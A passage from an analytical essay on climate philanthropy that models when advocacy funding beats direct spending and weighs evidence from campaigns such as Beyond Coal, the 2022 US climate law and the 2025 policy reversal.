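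With a long list of similar projects, returns would also fall slowly. *Against neglectedness* criticises 80,000 Hours' method for ignoring how steeply returns diminish, and argues that even a brief look at a problem gives better evidence than its funding total. In solar power, returns rose for a time. German subsidies in the 2000s helped cut the price of solar modules by 92% between 2000 and 2020, so a dollar spent later bought far more electricity than one spent earlier. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns can increase but thinks they rarely do across a whole problem.

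Grilo himself wanted the discussion to move from neglectedness to direct estimates of cost-effectiveness. Stein (2026), in *New Research*, describes how the research group Rethink Priorities attempted this by recalculating the harm from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide, so that it could compare climate gifts with global health gifts. Stein runs the climate-giving organisation Giving Green and, as he discloses, sits on Rethink Priorities' board.

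80,000 Hours' own climate profile contains a rough estimate of this kind, and it fits poorly with a ranking based on total spending. 80,000 Hours thinks a well-chosen $10 donation, for example to the Founders Pledge climate fund, could cut emissions by more than a person would by halving their own, which saves 2–10 tonnes a year. That is less than $1–5 a tonne, compared with an average of $29 for the measures on Project Drawdown's list. If the estimate is roughly right, trillions of dollars of climate finance have not used up the best opportunities for donors.

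## The case for comparing what the next gift changes

Anyone who judges a field by its total funding, whether gifts alone or all spending, assumes that more money from others leaves less to do. Founders Pledge sees a large public budget partly as an opportunity, because a donor may be able to improve how a government uses it. In his exchange with Vasco Grilo about nuclear war, Johannes Ackva suggested that extra government money sometimes does nothing to reduce a risk, but outsiders can influence where it goes. He thought a growing budget could make gifts more attractive in such cases.

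*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019), an essay on sharing credit, gives an invented example of how this could work. An Indian state of 10 million people spends $60 million on vaccination and reaches 30% of them. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, and coverage rises to 35%. The state paid $20 for each person vaccinated, while the charity paid 20 cents for each extra one. The reminders would achieve nothing without clinics, and they are cheap because the state has already paid for the clinics and nurses.

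A gift's leverage is how much of other people's money or conduct it changes per dollar given. The extra vaccinations would have cost $10 million at the state's price, so each dollar spent on reminders achieved as much as $100 of ordinary spending.

### From the larger budget to the gift

Writing for Founders Pledge, Ackva, Buxton-Walsh and Sandkühler started by comparing the sizes of the pools of money going to climate. Climate giving, at about $10 billion a year, was roughly 1,000 times as large as their own climate fund, and total climate spending was 100 times as large as climate giving. They concluded that a new donor would almost certainly do the most good by correcting the biases of the larger pools.

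*A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy* (Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh, 2021) looked for those biases by comparing where foundations' money went with where emissions would come from this century. The United States and Europe received about 45% of the money, although they will probably produce no more than a fifth of the emissions. Industry received about 2%. Gifts for clean electricity went almost entirely to renewables, with very little for nuclear power.

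A funding gap may have a good explanation. The guide accepts that rich countries deserve more funding than their share of emissions would suggest, because they develop most new energy technology and other countries copy their policies. It therefore looks for a bias that would explain the gap, and for expert evidence that the neglected solution matters. Nuclear power fits, because many environmentalists oppose it for reasons unrelated to the climate. This test answers Grilo's doubts about overlooked projects better than Ackva's reply at the time, because the donor has to say what everyone else got wrong.

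Founders Pledge advises donors who have found a blind spot to fund groups that can move public money and policy towards it. Ackva and colleagues first argue that this gives donors leverage, since society spends so much more on climate than donors do. They add that only governments can make some of the necessary changes, such as reforming reactor licensing, and that early public investment often determines what companies do later. In a country with a binding climate target, a private emissions cut may just make the target easier to meet, whereas a campaign can change the policy itself. They also suspect that donors give too little to advocacy because its results are uncertain and hard to credit to anyone.

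Only the argument from leverage depends on the size of the public budget, and even a trillion-dollar budget offers no leverage if campaigns cannot shift it.

The donor should also subtract what redirected money would have achieved in its other use. *Revisiting leverage* (2018), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives the example of an imaginary pill. A charity and a government each spend $5,000 on it and together save 1,000 lives. The government's money would otherwise have saved 250 lives, so the charity's $5,000 saved a net 750, at about $6.67 each. Treating the government's money as free would give $5 a life, and adding it to the charity's costs would give $10. A climate campaign that wins money from a health budget needs the same correction, though a climate donor may never notice the loss to health.

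### Estimating cost-effectiveness directly

Some people at Founders Pledge, like Grilo, would rather estimate cost-effectiveness directly, because neglectedness is only one influence on it. Cost-effectiveness also depends on how hard the problem is, how strong the opposition is, and how many people have to cooperate. If a donor knew that one group could avoid a tonne of emissions for $1 and another for $10, she would choose the first, even if it worked in the more crowded part of the field.

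Such estimates exist for climate advocacy. Ackva's *An update to our thinking on climate change* said the Clean Air Task Force, which lobbies for neglected energy technologies, could very likely avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide for $1 or less. But according to the 2021 guide, the true cost for any one project of this kind might be anywhere from a tenth of a cent to $10 a tonne, a 10,000-fold range.

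Ackva and colleagues reply that a donor only needs to know which option is better. Most people don't know their exact chance of dying on the road, but they know that a motorcycle is more dangerous than a car. Such comparisons work fairly well within climate, where tonnes of avoided emissions provide a common unit. AI safety has no such unit, so a donor choosing between the two fields will probably look at funding totals again and need a rule for interpreting them.

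### An illustrative model

A simple model can supply one. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

Suppose others spend F dollars a year on a field's ordinary work, such as building power lines or running experiments. Influence funding of S dollars a year makes that spending more useful. If S rises by 1%, the usefulness of each ordinary dollar rises by k%. With a k of 0.05, for example, 1% more influence funding makes ordinary spending 0.05% more useful. Total useful spending is then F × S^k. If returns to useful spending diminish logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours assumes for spending in general, then:

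benefit = b · ln(F · S^k) = b · ln F + b · k · ln S

The constant b is larger for problems that are more serious or easier to solve. Because the slope of ln x is 1/x, the next dollar of each kind is worth:

- influence funding: bk/S
- ordinary spending: b/F

Surprisingly, F drops out of the first result. If F is $1 billion, S is $10 million and k is 0.05, an extra $100,000 of influence funding raises S by 1%, which makes the $1 billion 0.05% more useful. That is as good as $500,000 of extra ordinary spending, so the leverage is 5. If F were $10 billion, the same gift would be as good as $5 million of extra ordinary spending, and the leverage would be 50. But returns have diminished further in the larger field, so an extra dollar of ordinary spending does only a tenth as much good there, and the gift is worth the same.

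A donor therefore cannot rank fields by their leverage. A group that moves $50 for every dollar it receives may do no more good than one that moves $5 in a smaller field.

Within one field, the size of the public budget does matter. Influence funding beats ordinary spending when bk/S is greater than b/F, which simplifies to k > S/F. If F is $1 billion and S is $10 million, the threshold is 0.01. At that value of k, an extra $100,000 for advocacy raises the usefulness of the $1 billion by 0.01%. This gain is worth $100,000, the same as spending the money on ordinary work. If F were $10 billion, the threshold would be only 0.001.

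Founders Pledge is therefore right that when a public budget is large, donors do better to fund advocacy than to add to the budget. A donor who wants to help the climate has strong reason to choose a good campaign over another solar farm. But the model gives her no reason to prefer climate advocacy to advocacy on a problem with a much smaller budget.

### Which total to use

The value of a gift that influences others depends on k/S, so it should be compared with other influence funding. If a gift adds to the work itself, the comparison is with everything already spent on that work, because its value depends on 1/F. In both cases, b adjusts for how serious and solvable the problem is.

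In *How philanthropy can drive systematic climate risk reduction*, Ackva compared influence funding in this way before the 2024 US election. People were already spending more than $15 billion to influence the result, so Ackva thought additional money was extremely unlikely to make a significant difference. Charities are also barred from election spending. Right-of-centre climate groups received about $30 million, and progressive ones more than $300 million. If k were the same for all three, a dollar for the right-of-centre groups would be worth ten times as much as one for the progressive groups and 500 times as much as one spent on the election. The values of k surely differ, since the winner of a presidential election has a large effect on climate policy, but election spending would need a k 500 times that of the right-of-centre groups to be worth as much per dollar.

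It is harder to choose between an influence gift in one field and a direct gift in another. Suppose two problems are equally serious and solvable. In the first field, governments spend $1 billion, donors spend $10 million on influencing them, and k is 0.05. In the second, donors spend $100 million on research and are the only funders. The first field looks ten times as neglected if we count only gifts, but the second looks about ten times as neglected if we count all spending. In the model, the next advocacy dollar in the first field is worth 0.05b/$10 million, or b/$200 million, while the next research dollar in the second is worth b/$100 million, which is only twice as much.

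With the same spending totals, the two gifts would be equally good if k were 0.1, and advocacy in the first field would be twice as good if k were 0.2. The answer depends on k, which no funding database records.

Many gifts both pay for direct work and influence what others do. A study of how AI models deceive their users adds to safety research, and it may also lead a government to require tests for deception. Counting the study as only research or only influence would undervalue it.

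### Where the model fails

Returns may not be logarithmic. The usual argument that they are starts from a problem of unknown difficulty. If solving it is as likely to cost between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million, each tenfold increase in money adds the same chance of success. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* considers a whole area containing many such problems, for example lobbying for a range of related policy changes.

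Coefficient Giving treats returns to grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it modelled GiveWell's returns with a gentler curve, according to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*. Doubling the money reduces the value of the next dollar by about 23% on the gentler curve, compared with 50% on the logarithmic one. F then no longer cancels out. If the budget is ten times as large, a gift still redirects ten times as much money, but each dollar is worth about 42% as much, so the gift is worth about 4.2 times as much. This supports Ackva's suggestion that larger budgets can make gifts more attractive. If returns fell faster than logarithmically, larger budgets would make influence gifts worth less.

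The threshold is more robust because influence funding and ordinary spending both raise the same quantity, useful spending (F × S^k), so the shape of the curve affects them equally. As long as the good done rises with useful spending, the next dollar does more good as influence funding when k exceeds S/F.

The formula is also unreliable when S is close to zero. It implies that ordinary spending would be useless without advocates, and that the first dollar of advocacy would be almost infinitely valuable. In practice, a single campaigner with a tiny budget may achieve nothing until she can hire a lawyer or an economist. So a low S in a new field is weak evidence of a very high return.

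The model's least realistic assumption is that k is constant. Ackva, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust to Risk*, argue that nearly all high-impact climate giving works through politics, so any threat to the political system also threatens the gifts. Founders Pledge describes how a grant leads to a campaign, then a new policy, then a change within the country and finally an effect on the rest of the world. In a hostile period, a campaign is less likely to win a policy, companies are less likely to trust that the policy will last, and a later government is more likely to repeal it. If each of these three steps had an 80% chance of going well in a good year and a 50% chance in a bad one, the chance that all three go well would fall from 51% to 12.5%.

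Politics can also change what advocates should try to do. In the early 2020s, when climate budgets were growing, Founders Pledge mostly tried to direct more of the money to neglected technologies. Since late 2023 it has put more into defending the budgets and agencies. The model can cover both, because making a budget 1% larger is worth as much as making it 1% more useful. But k then has to include money advocates saved from cuts as well as money they redirected.

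A donor can still act without knowing k exactly. The 2021 guide compares a certain cut of 10 units of carbon dioxide with a coin toss that cuts either 30 units or nothing. The coin toss cuts 15 units on average, so a donor who cares only about the expected result should take it. The value of influence funding is proportional to k, so she can likewise use her average estimate of k.

This shortcut fails when k and b are correlated. Advocacy that succeeds only under friendly governments may work best when it is least needed. Ackva and his colleagues look for groups with the opposite pattern, such as conservative ones that can defend clean energy when Republicans hold power, because extra emissions do more damage in a world that is already failing to cut them. For such groups, the average of b × k is higher than the product of the two separate averages.

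Advocacy can also provoke opposition. If opponents match every extra dollar, both sides may spend more without moving policy. Raising S by 1% then changes nothing, so k is zero, and it can even be negative. Ackva and colleagues accept that advocates in a crowded debate may achieve nothing or provoke their opponents, and they later accused large environmental groups of slowing clean energy by opposing faster permits. A donor who uses a field's average k may therefore badly misjudge a particular group.

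### When several funders claim the same effect

Estimates of k usually start from what funders and campaigners say they achieved, and several may claim the same result. *Triple counting impact in EA* (2018) compares this with the World Health Organization's death statistics in the 1990s, when teams working on different diseases sometimes counted the same death two or three times.

The problem can arise even when every claim is true. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* describes four organisations that are all necessary to a project. Each can truthfully say that the whole benefit would have been lost without it, but together they produced that benefit only once. According to the essay, this is especially common in policy advocacy, where a law may need a researcher to design it, a campaign to make it popular and a lobbyist to find the votes.

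Suppose ten foundations each give $1 million to a coalition that redirects $100 million of public money, and the coalition would have failed if any one of them had not given. Each can claim leverage of 100, but together they spent $10 million and achieved leverage of 10. An analyst who added up their claims would count $1 billion of redirected money instead of $100 million. The next donor could be misled even more, because her $1 million may redirect nothing if the coalition already has all the money it needs.

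Sempere proposes dividing the credit with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds across every order in which they could have joined. In one of his examples, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as useful. Their combined spending is worth $1.4 million of bed nets. Without the malaria charity, Gates would have achieved $200,000 worth of good elsewhere, so the charity can claim $1.2 million. Gates can claim its $400,000, which brings the claims to $1.6 million, more than the combined spending.

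The charity adds $1 million if it joins first and $1.2 million if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, $1.1 million. Gates adds $200,000 by joining first or $400,000 by joining second, which averages $300,000. The shares now add up to $1.4 million.

The result can depend on how finely one divides the participants. In the vaccination example, treating the state as one participant gives the charity credit for 250,000 extra vaccinations, at 40 cents each. Counting it as ten agencies, all of them necessary, would reduce the charity's share to about 45,000, at $2.20 each. The reminders would be just as effective, but the charity's cost advantage over the government would shrink from about 46 times to about 8.

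Dividing credit among donors can also lead to a bad decision about the next gift. A commenter on *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* imagines a $2 action that would secure a $1 billion benefit after many others have done their part. If the donor's share of the credit were only a billionth, she would count $1 of benefit and refuse to pay. She ought to pay, because the benefit depends on her decision. A donor deciding what to do next should ask what would happen without her gift, including how other funders would respond.

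Asking what the next gift changes also weakens some claims about leverage. GiveWell warns that when $1 appears to cause someone else to spend $9, the small donor may be the one whose money is being leveraged. The larger funder may have planned to spend the $9 anyway and offered it as a match to attract the small donor's dollar. If so, the small donor would be wrong to count the $9 as her own effect.

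For the model, it is safest to estimate k for all influence funding together. An analyst would estimate how much more useful public and private spending would become if total S rose by 1%, counting each policy change once even if several funders claimed it. This prevents double counting but gives only an average for the field. A donor choosing a particular group would still need to find out whether it needs her money and what its other funders would do if she didn't give.

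## Does climate philanthropy redirect public and private money?

Nobody publishes a total for influence funding in climate, and researchers disagree about what would have happened without even the best-studied campaign.

### What climate gifts pay for

Esmaeili and colleagues sorted about $16.4 billion of foundation grants from 2019 to 2023 by purpose. The table below groups their categories, and the last column is a judgement based on their definitions.

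| Purpose | Average per year ($m) | Share | Influence funding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public engagement | 380 | 11% | Nearly all |
| Governance, diplomacy and lawsuits | 295 | 8% | Nearly all |
| Sustainable finance | 225 | 6% | Mostly |
| Opposing coal, oil and gas | 190 | 5% | Nearly all |
| Electricity, transport, buildings, industry and cities | 815 | 23% | Mixed |
| Forests, food and farming | 535 | 15% | Mixed |
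| Carbon removal, methane and similar pollutants | 260 | 7% | Mixed |
| General support for organisations | 385 | 11% | Unknown |
| Other, including research | 415 | 12% | Mixed |

The amounts are approximate because they are sums of rounded regional figures. The first four rows make up about 31% of the money. The share that is influence funding may be slightly lower, because "sustainable finance" includes some investments that foundations make themselves.

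The mixed rows are harder to divide because a clean electricity grant might buy solar panels for a village, or it might pay for a campaign to change how a regulator rewards power companies. Some grants do both. More than 20 foundations set up the Global Methane Hub in 2021 with $223 million, and it has supported satellites that detect methane leaks. The satellites are equipment meant to help governments enforce limits on methane.

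If half the money in the mixed and unknown rows also went to influence, the share would be about two-thirds. Foundations gave $6 billion in 2024, so the two shares put influence funding at $1.9–3.9 billion.

That range covers only foundations. Individuals gave perhaps up to twice as much, and nobody has sorted their gifts by purpose. The $1.9 billion is only 10–16% of the $11.7–18.4 billion that ClimateWorks estimates for all mitigation giving in 2024. Foundations spend heavily on influence, but there is no good evidence that most climate giving goes to it.

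An older breakdown is similar. Matthew Nisbet, a communications professor at Northeastern University, examined more than $500 million in climate and energy grants from 19 large US funders between 2011 and 2015. According to Inside Philanthropy's *A Bigger Tent*, 27% went to communication, media and mobilisation, and about a quarter to promoting renewable energy and efficiency.

The money is hard to trace to its final use because so much of it passes through intermediaries. Environmental Funders Network's *Where the Green Grants Went 9* lists the 25 organisations that received the most environmental money from UK foundations in 2021/22. Fourteen of them, including ClimateWorks, which received £25.5 million, pass grants on to other groups.

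### The campaign against US coal plants

In 2011 Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, and the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, launched Beyond Coal, a campaign to close America's coal-fired power plants. Bloomberg's foundation had given the campaign more than $174 million by 2021, according to The Conversation's *What's really driving coal power's demise*.

The Beyond Coal campaign put public pressure on power companies and politicians and brought lawsuits against particular plants. It also sent lawyers to hearings at state utility commissions, the regulators that help decide whether a plant stays open. Storrow (2019), in *How much credit can Beyond Coal claim for plant closures?*, quotes the campaign's leader saying that for decades only power companies, consumer advocates and big industrial customers had turned up at these hearings. Donors were paying for lawyers to make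 an argument that none of these groups had a reason to make.

Drake and York (2021), in *Kicking Ash*, tested whether this worked. They used a statistical model to estimate how much each of several pressures shortened the lives of US coal units (a plant may have several), with data from 2008 to 2016, when 348 units closed or switched to gas. Beyond Coal had the largest effect per targeted unit, bringing closure forward by an average of 24.4 months. A federal rule on soot and smog that drifts across state lines shortened the life of each affected unit by about 21 months, but it applied to many more units and so had the larger total effect, at 1,170 years of lost operation.

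Bloomberg Philanthropies, the campaign's funder, claimed much more. It described the campaign and its allies as having "secured" the coal retirements since 2010, and credited those retirements with preventing 7,029 premature deaths. The Sierra Club's *Beyond Coal* counts 390 plants that have closed or plan to. Coal units normally run for 50–60 years, so many of those plants were near the end of their lives anyway. If Drake and York are right, the campaign can take credit for avoiding about two years of pollution from each targeted unit, but not for the closure itself.

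Other economists attribute most of coal's decline to cheap natural gas. Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock estimate in *The Effects of Fuel Prices, Environmental Regulations, and Other Factors* that the fall in the price of gas relative to coal caused 92% of the drop in US coal production from 2008 to 2016, and that environmental rules caused another 6%. A second analysis, described in AAU's *Natural Gas and Wind Energy Killed Coal, Not 'War on Coal'*, found that cheap gas and growing wind power were hurting coal more than regulation was.

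These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Coglianese and his co-authors explain how much coal the country produced, while Drake and York explain when units closed. A power company can burn less coal for years without shutting a plant, so gas could account for most of the lost production while lawsuits and regulators determined the closing date. Some conflict remains, because Drake and York found no evidence that low gas prices hastened closures, only that steadier gas prices did. That would surprise market analysts, one of whom told Storrow that the campaign's impact "paled compared to cold, hard economics".

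The campaign's effect may also have been smaller than estimated. In *Coal-Fired Power Plant Retirements in the United States*, Davis, Holladay and Sims (2021) modelled how coal generators would respond to new policies and found that a carbon tax of $51 a ton would bring closures forward by about two years. It would be surprising if a campaign costing less than $20 million a year had as large an effect on each plant it targeted. A likely explanation for the high estimate is that the campaign chose some plants because they were already vulnerable, in ways that the data used to estimate its effect did not fully capture.

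The same model supports one of the better arguments for the campaign, that advocates may achieve more by stopping states from subsidizing old plants than by making coal more expensive. A subsidy of $20 per megawatt-hour kept the average generator open six years longer. Coal plants emit roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so the tax was more than twice as large as the subsidy, yet it had only a third of the effect.

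Leah Stokes, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, gave Storrow an example from Ohio. State regulators agreed in 2015 to let the power company FirstEnergy buy electricity from a subsidiary that ran its struggling coal and nuclear plants. The federal energy regulator blocked the plan, the state approved a smaller one, and environmental groups challenged that in court. Stokes argued that economics alone cannot close plants in states like Ohio, because somebody has to oppose the company before the regulator.

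A rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of the effect. Drake and York estimate that the closures, whatever their cause, cut emissions by 104–178 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, after allowing for other coal plants that ran more to fill the gap. That is about 0.3–0.5 million tonnes for each of the 348 units. Suppose the campaign brought forward 100 closures by two years:

- emissions avoided: 100 units × 2 years × 0.3–0.5 million tonnes = about 60–100 million tonnes
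- cost to donors: $174 million ÷ 60–100 million tonnes = about $1.70–2.90 a tonne

If the true effect was a tenth as large, the cost was $17–29 a tonne. The measures on Project Drawdown's list cost an average of $29 a tonne, so a dollar given to the campaign had the same effect as $1–17 of ordinary climate spending.

The number of closures is an assumption, and halving it would double the cost per tonne. The $174 million figure overstates the campaign's cost by including gifts made after 2016, but understates it by leaving out the budgets of more than a hundred allied organisations and the cost of replacement power. The estimates still span a seventeenfold range, although the evidence is better than for most climate advocacy.

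### Grants before the 2021 and 2022 climate laws

After Joe Biden won the presidency in 2020, Founders Pledge made two grants to influence the spending laws he had promised. One went to the Clean Air Task Force, to promote neglected energy technologies, and the other to Carbon180, which promotes removing carbon dioxide from the air. Staff at both groups could brief officials and suggest wording while Congress was still writing the bills.

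Congress passed an infrastructure law in 2021 and the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022. Johannes Ackva, who manages the fund that made the grants, told 80,000 Hours that the laws supported a wider range of technologies, and did more to reduce global emissions, than they might have otherwise. He presented this as the fund's first visible result.

It is hard to say what share of the credit these grants deserve, because other donors were paying for the same staff. Founders Pledge's *Updates from Climate Change Fund grantees* puts its total support for the Clean Air Task Force at more than $4.5 million, including later work outside the United States. The Hewlett Foundation's *Clean Air Task Force* records a $1 million grant in December 2020, and the MacArthur Foundation's *Clean Air Task Force* lists $1.5 million over three years from 2020. The Hewlett Foundation also funds Carbon180.

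Congress had its own reasons to include a wide range of technologies. The Senate was evenly divided, so Democrats needed all of their votes to pass the 2022 law, including that of Joe Manchin from coal-producing West Virginia. Support for carbon capture and nuclear power made the law easier for him to accept, and companies in those industries also lobbied for it. The advocates may still have mattered, for instance by having workable proposals ready when senators wanted them.

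Founders Pledge says that Carbon180's earlier work, on a budget of less than $500,000, influenced an increase in federal research funding for carbon removal to $68 million in 2020. If Carbon180 was responsible for the whole $68 million, each dollar of its budget led to at least $136 in federal funding. But some of that money predated the increase, and other people also wanted the increase. Founders Pledge accepts that the precise cost-effectiveness of such work is very difficult to evaluate.

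Both accounts come from the funder. An outside evaluation would struggle to confirm or refute them, because the grants could have been worthwhile even if their effect was too small for anyone to detect by reading the 2022 law or measuring emissions. The law offered hundreds of billions of dollars in tax credits and subsidies. If the Clean Air Task Force made $100 billion of that 0.0045% more useful, it would have repaid the $4.5 million.

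This makes the grants a reasonable gamble, since a donor can believe that a competent group had a better than one in 20,000 chance of noticeably improving the law. But the law's passage is poor evidence that the group improved it.

### The cap-and-trade campaign

Foundations had tried and failed to win a national climate law a decade earlier. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited total emissions and issued permits that companies could buy and sell. Senate leaders gave up on it in 2010 without a vote.

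Foundations and green groups had united behind what The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations are losing the fight against climate change* calls a "well-funded, tightly managed campaign". The campaign's exact cost is uncertain. By the time of the article, the two largest channels for this kind of money, ClimateWorks and the Energy Foundation, had taken in $1.3 billion and $940 million since 2008, but they spent much of it abroad and on other work. Issues in Science and Technology's *Sciences, Publics, Politics*, an essay by Nisbet, names the bill and the negotiations that led to the 2015 Paris climate agreement as the two most notable priorities among several billion dollars in policy grants since the 1990s.

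The Chronicle blames the defeat partly on a failure to build popular support, and Nisbet's research suggests the same. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?*, he found that funders treated climate change mainly as a market problem and favoured insider groups that negotiated with industry over those that organised the public. The recession had also made voters wary of higher energy prices, so a better campaign might still have lost.

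Donors could reasonably have backed the bill even if they expected it to fail. If a $200 million campaign had a one in ten chance of redirecting $10 billion, its expected leverage would be 5, or $5 redirected for every dollar spent. If the chance were one in a hundred, the expected leverage would be 0.5, and the donors would have done better to spend the money directly on solar panels. A single defeat is not enough to tell which odds the campaign faced.

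But if an analyst credits donors with the 2022 law and leaves out what they spent on the failed 2010 bill, climate advocacy will look far more effective than it has been. The large foundations also seem to have learned little from the defeat. Nisbet found that for the next five years they kept to the policy and technology plan they had followed for decades.

### What else moves climate investment

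Solar power is the biggest success in climate investment, but donors can claim only a small share of the credit. The subsidies that drove down its price came from Germany, California and a few other places. Ackva told 80,000 Hours that many of the early investments in renewables "were actually not motivated by climate change". He said solar and wind appealed to environmentalists from the late 1960s because they suited a vision of small, decentralised communities, and that this popularity later made very generous subsidies possible.

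Ackva disagreed with his interviewer's suggestion that solar and wind might simply have been the most promising technologies from the start. He thinks sustained public support makes a technology cheap, and that with a different political history, nuclear power might be cheap today. If he is right, politics partly caused the fall in costs, so the two aren't rival explanations for the boom. This supports the general case for advocacy, but gives little support to the claim that donors caused the boom, since the political pressure came from voters and social movements as well as from grant-funded organisations.

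Where foundations gave their money also suggests that much of the growth happened without donors. China leads in clean energy manufacturing largely because its government treated solar panels, batteries and electric cars as strategic industries. China received about 4% of foundation climate money between 2019 and 2023, according to data from Esmaeili and colleagues. Foreign foundations may have influenced some Chinese policies, but they probably don't explain an industrial strategy of that size.

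Energy security is another motive that does not depend on climate donors. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led European governments to look for other sources of energy. Ackva and colleagues think the resulting price rises reduced political support for climate policy. They also argue that many of the most useful steps today, such as making it easier to build power lines, no longer need a climate justification. In their view, renewables and electric cars are cheap enough to keep spreading regardless.

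If renewables will spread regardless, gifts that promote them make less difference. Yet clean electricity is still the top sector for foundations, at $840 million in 2024, according to Menon and Dooley. Some of that money goes to places where obstacles such as poor grids or hostile regulators still hold back cheap solar power, and it could matter a great deal there. A gift that speeds up a solar farm in a country already building them quickly probably changes little.

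Private investors supply about 62% of climate finance, and policy can redirect only part of it. If a family would have bought an electric car anyway, a tax credit changes only who pays for it. Investors may also act before a law passes. Private investment in clean technology rose by about 50% in the year before the Inflation Reduction Act passed, according to Ackva and colleagues. Some investors were probably anticipating new subsidies, while others were responding to lower costs.

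Coal plants provide some of the few direct measurements. The federal soot and smog rule and a modelled $51 carbon tax each shortened a coal unit's life by roughly two years, about 4% of a normal lifespan. Davis and colleagues expected three-quarters of US coal capacity to close within twenty years, and concluded that policy had limited influence on when plants closed.

New investment may respond more strongly than existing plants do, because a company that has not yet built anything has more choices. Ackva makes this point about coal plants in Asia, many of which are so new that closing them early would be extremely expensive. A policy that had stopped their construction would have avoided decades of emissions. Donors' influence is therefore worth most before companies have invested.

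### The US reversal since 2025

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and in July Congress repealed most of the tax credits for wind, solar and electric cars. It kept credits for clean manufacturing and for newer technologies that can supply power around the clock. The administration also cancelled energy research projects, cut staff at the Department of Energy and made it harder for renewable projects to get permits. Ackva and colleagues estimate that the reversal undid only about half of US climate policy and funding, leaving more in place than in early 2021. Their estimate comes from a funder with an interest in showing that policy gains last.

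If the estimate is right, donors kept more than half of what they had won. Suppose a campaign deserved credit for $100 million of extra clean investment, spread evenly over ten years, but Congress repeals half of the policy after three. The campaign would then have moved $30 million in the first three years and $35 million in the other seven, for a total of $65 million, which reduces its leverage by about a third.

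The Founders Pledge grants may have held up better because they supported newer technologies, and Congress spared many of the credits for those technologies. But the cuts to energy research undermine the grants.

Supporters of the 2022 law expected the Republican states that received most of the investment to defend it. But Ackva and colleagues report that the companies with the most to lose often did not defend it, and that Republicans in Congress put other demands first. Donors who had counted on new industries to protect the law were too optimistic.

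Founders Pledge had already begun to spend more on defending existing programmes. By its own account, its clearest success was helping to defend the Loan Programs Office, which lends federal money to new energy projects. It granted $1 million for conservative groups to defend the office, and a law later kept the office and gave it a new programme with $1 billion in funding authority. If the grant raised the chance of that outcome by one percentage point, it secured an expected $10 million in funding authority.

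The office might have survived without the grant, though. Trump's energy secretary praised it as one of the government's most efficient ways to finance energy. He may have said so because conservative groups had persuaded him, or because the office could lend to nuclear plants that the administration already wanted. With a new purpose, the office may also make different loans, so the climate benefit could be smaller than its budget suggests.

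The reversal also showed how fragile funding for advocacy can be. Breakthrough Energy, the largest funder of advocacy for energy innovation, closed its policy programme in March 2025. Within a month, Founders Pledge gave $3.5 million so that former staff could continue their work. The grant may have kept several advocacy groups from losing their coordinator during a budget fight, though it did not change public spending by itself.

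The reversal means that campaigns face a hostile government and are harder to win, but also that they have more money to defend. Donors can also fund campaigns elsewhere. The European Union is negotiating a 2028–2034 budget with about €700 billion for climate and the environment, and in May 2026 Founders Pledge gave $1.3 million for advocacy that includes work on that budget.

### International public finance

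In 2009, rich countries promised to provide or attract $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2020. *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026), from the environmental group NRDC, reports that they missed the target in 2020 and 2021 and met it in 2022. In 2023 and 2024, public money alone exceeded $100 billion, more than $10 billion above its 2022 level. NRDC thinks the total almost certainly passed $100 billion again in 2025.

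So far, the retreat is clearer in governments' plans than in these totals. The United States has withdrawn from most climate diplomacy, and the EU and the United Kingdom have put defence ahead of climate, according to Devex's *What you need to understand about climate and development in 2026* (2026). In June 2026 the World Bank, under pressure from the Trump administration, dropped its target of devoting 45% of its financing to projects with climate benefits. Because aid budgets take time to turn into projects, a fall might not appear in the totals for a year or two.

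Philanthropy has filled at least one small funding gap. UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026) lists $31.5 million in voluntary contributions to the UN's climate secretariat in the first half of 2026. Four foundations gave 59% of that total, including $12.05 million from Bloomberg Philanthropies and $6.2 million from the Wellcome Trust. Germany gave $6.7 million, and the United States is not listed. Half a year of data is not enough to prove that the foundations gave because the United States had not.

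Donors cannot replace lost public money on a larger scale. If international public climate finance fell by 10%, replacing the lost $10 billion would take more than half of what foundations and individuals give for mitigation worldwide. Foundations also give mostly outside the countries that this finance supports. Menon and Dooley report that more than 70% of the 2024 grants aimed at a single country or region went to the United States and Europe. A donor who wants to protect this finance would do better to fund campaigns that defend aid budgets than to try to replace the lost money.

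### How much influence the evidence supports

The highest leverage claimed for individual grants cannot be typical. If each dollar of the $1.9–3.9 billion a year in influence funding moved $1,000 on average, donors would be responsible for $1.9–3.9 trillion of spending a year, about as much as all climate finance or more. At $100 per dollar, they would be responsible for 9–19% of climate finance, which is hard to believe when Chinese industrial policy, cheap technology and energy security explain so much of its growth. At $10 per dollar, their share would be 1–2%, which is plausible but would be very difficult to detect.

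Beyond Coal, the only case here with a statistical estimate of its effect, had leverage of roughly 1–17 on the assumptions above. Researchers and journalists paid attention to it because many coal plants closed, so the average campaign probably did worse. The cap-and-trade campaign moved little or no money. Some smaller grants may have had leverage in the hundreds, but the evidence for this comes from the funders.

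Average leverage between zero and about 15 fits all of this evidence, and the lower half of that range seems more likely. In the earlier model, this corresponds to a k between zero and 0.03. Influence funding does better than ordinary climate spending once its leverage passes 1, so the evidence modestly favours advocacy. It doesn't justify assuming that a typical gift moves a hundred times its value, and the next gift may do less than the average one.

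An experiment could narrow the range considerably. State utility commissions hear many cases each year about old power plants and plans for new ones, and advocates lack the lawyers to attend them all. Funders could list 200 suitable cases, choose 100 by lottery and pay for lawyers and economists in those. Researchers would then compare the two groups by what regulators decided, what power companies built and how much the plants emitted over the next ten years. The lottery would remove the main doubt about Beyond Coal, which is that the campaign may have picked plants that were about to close.

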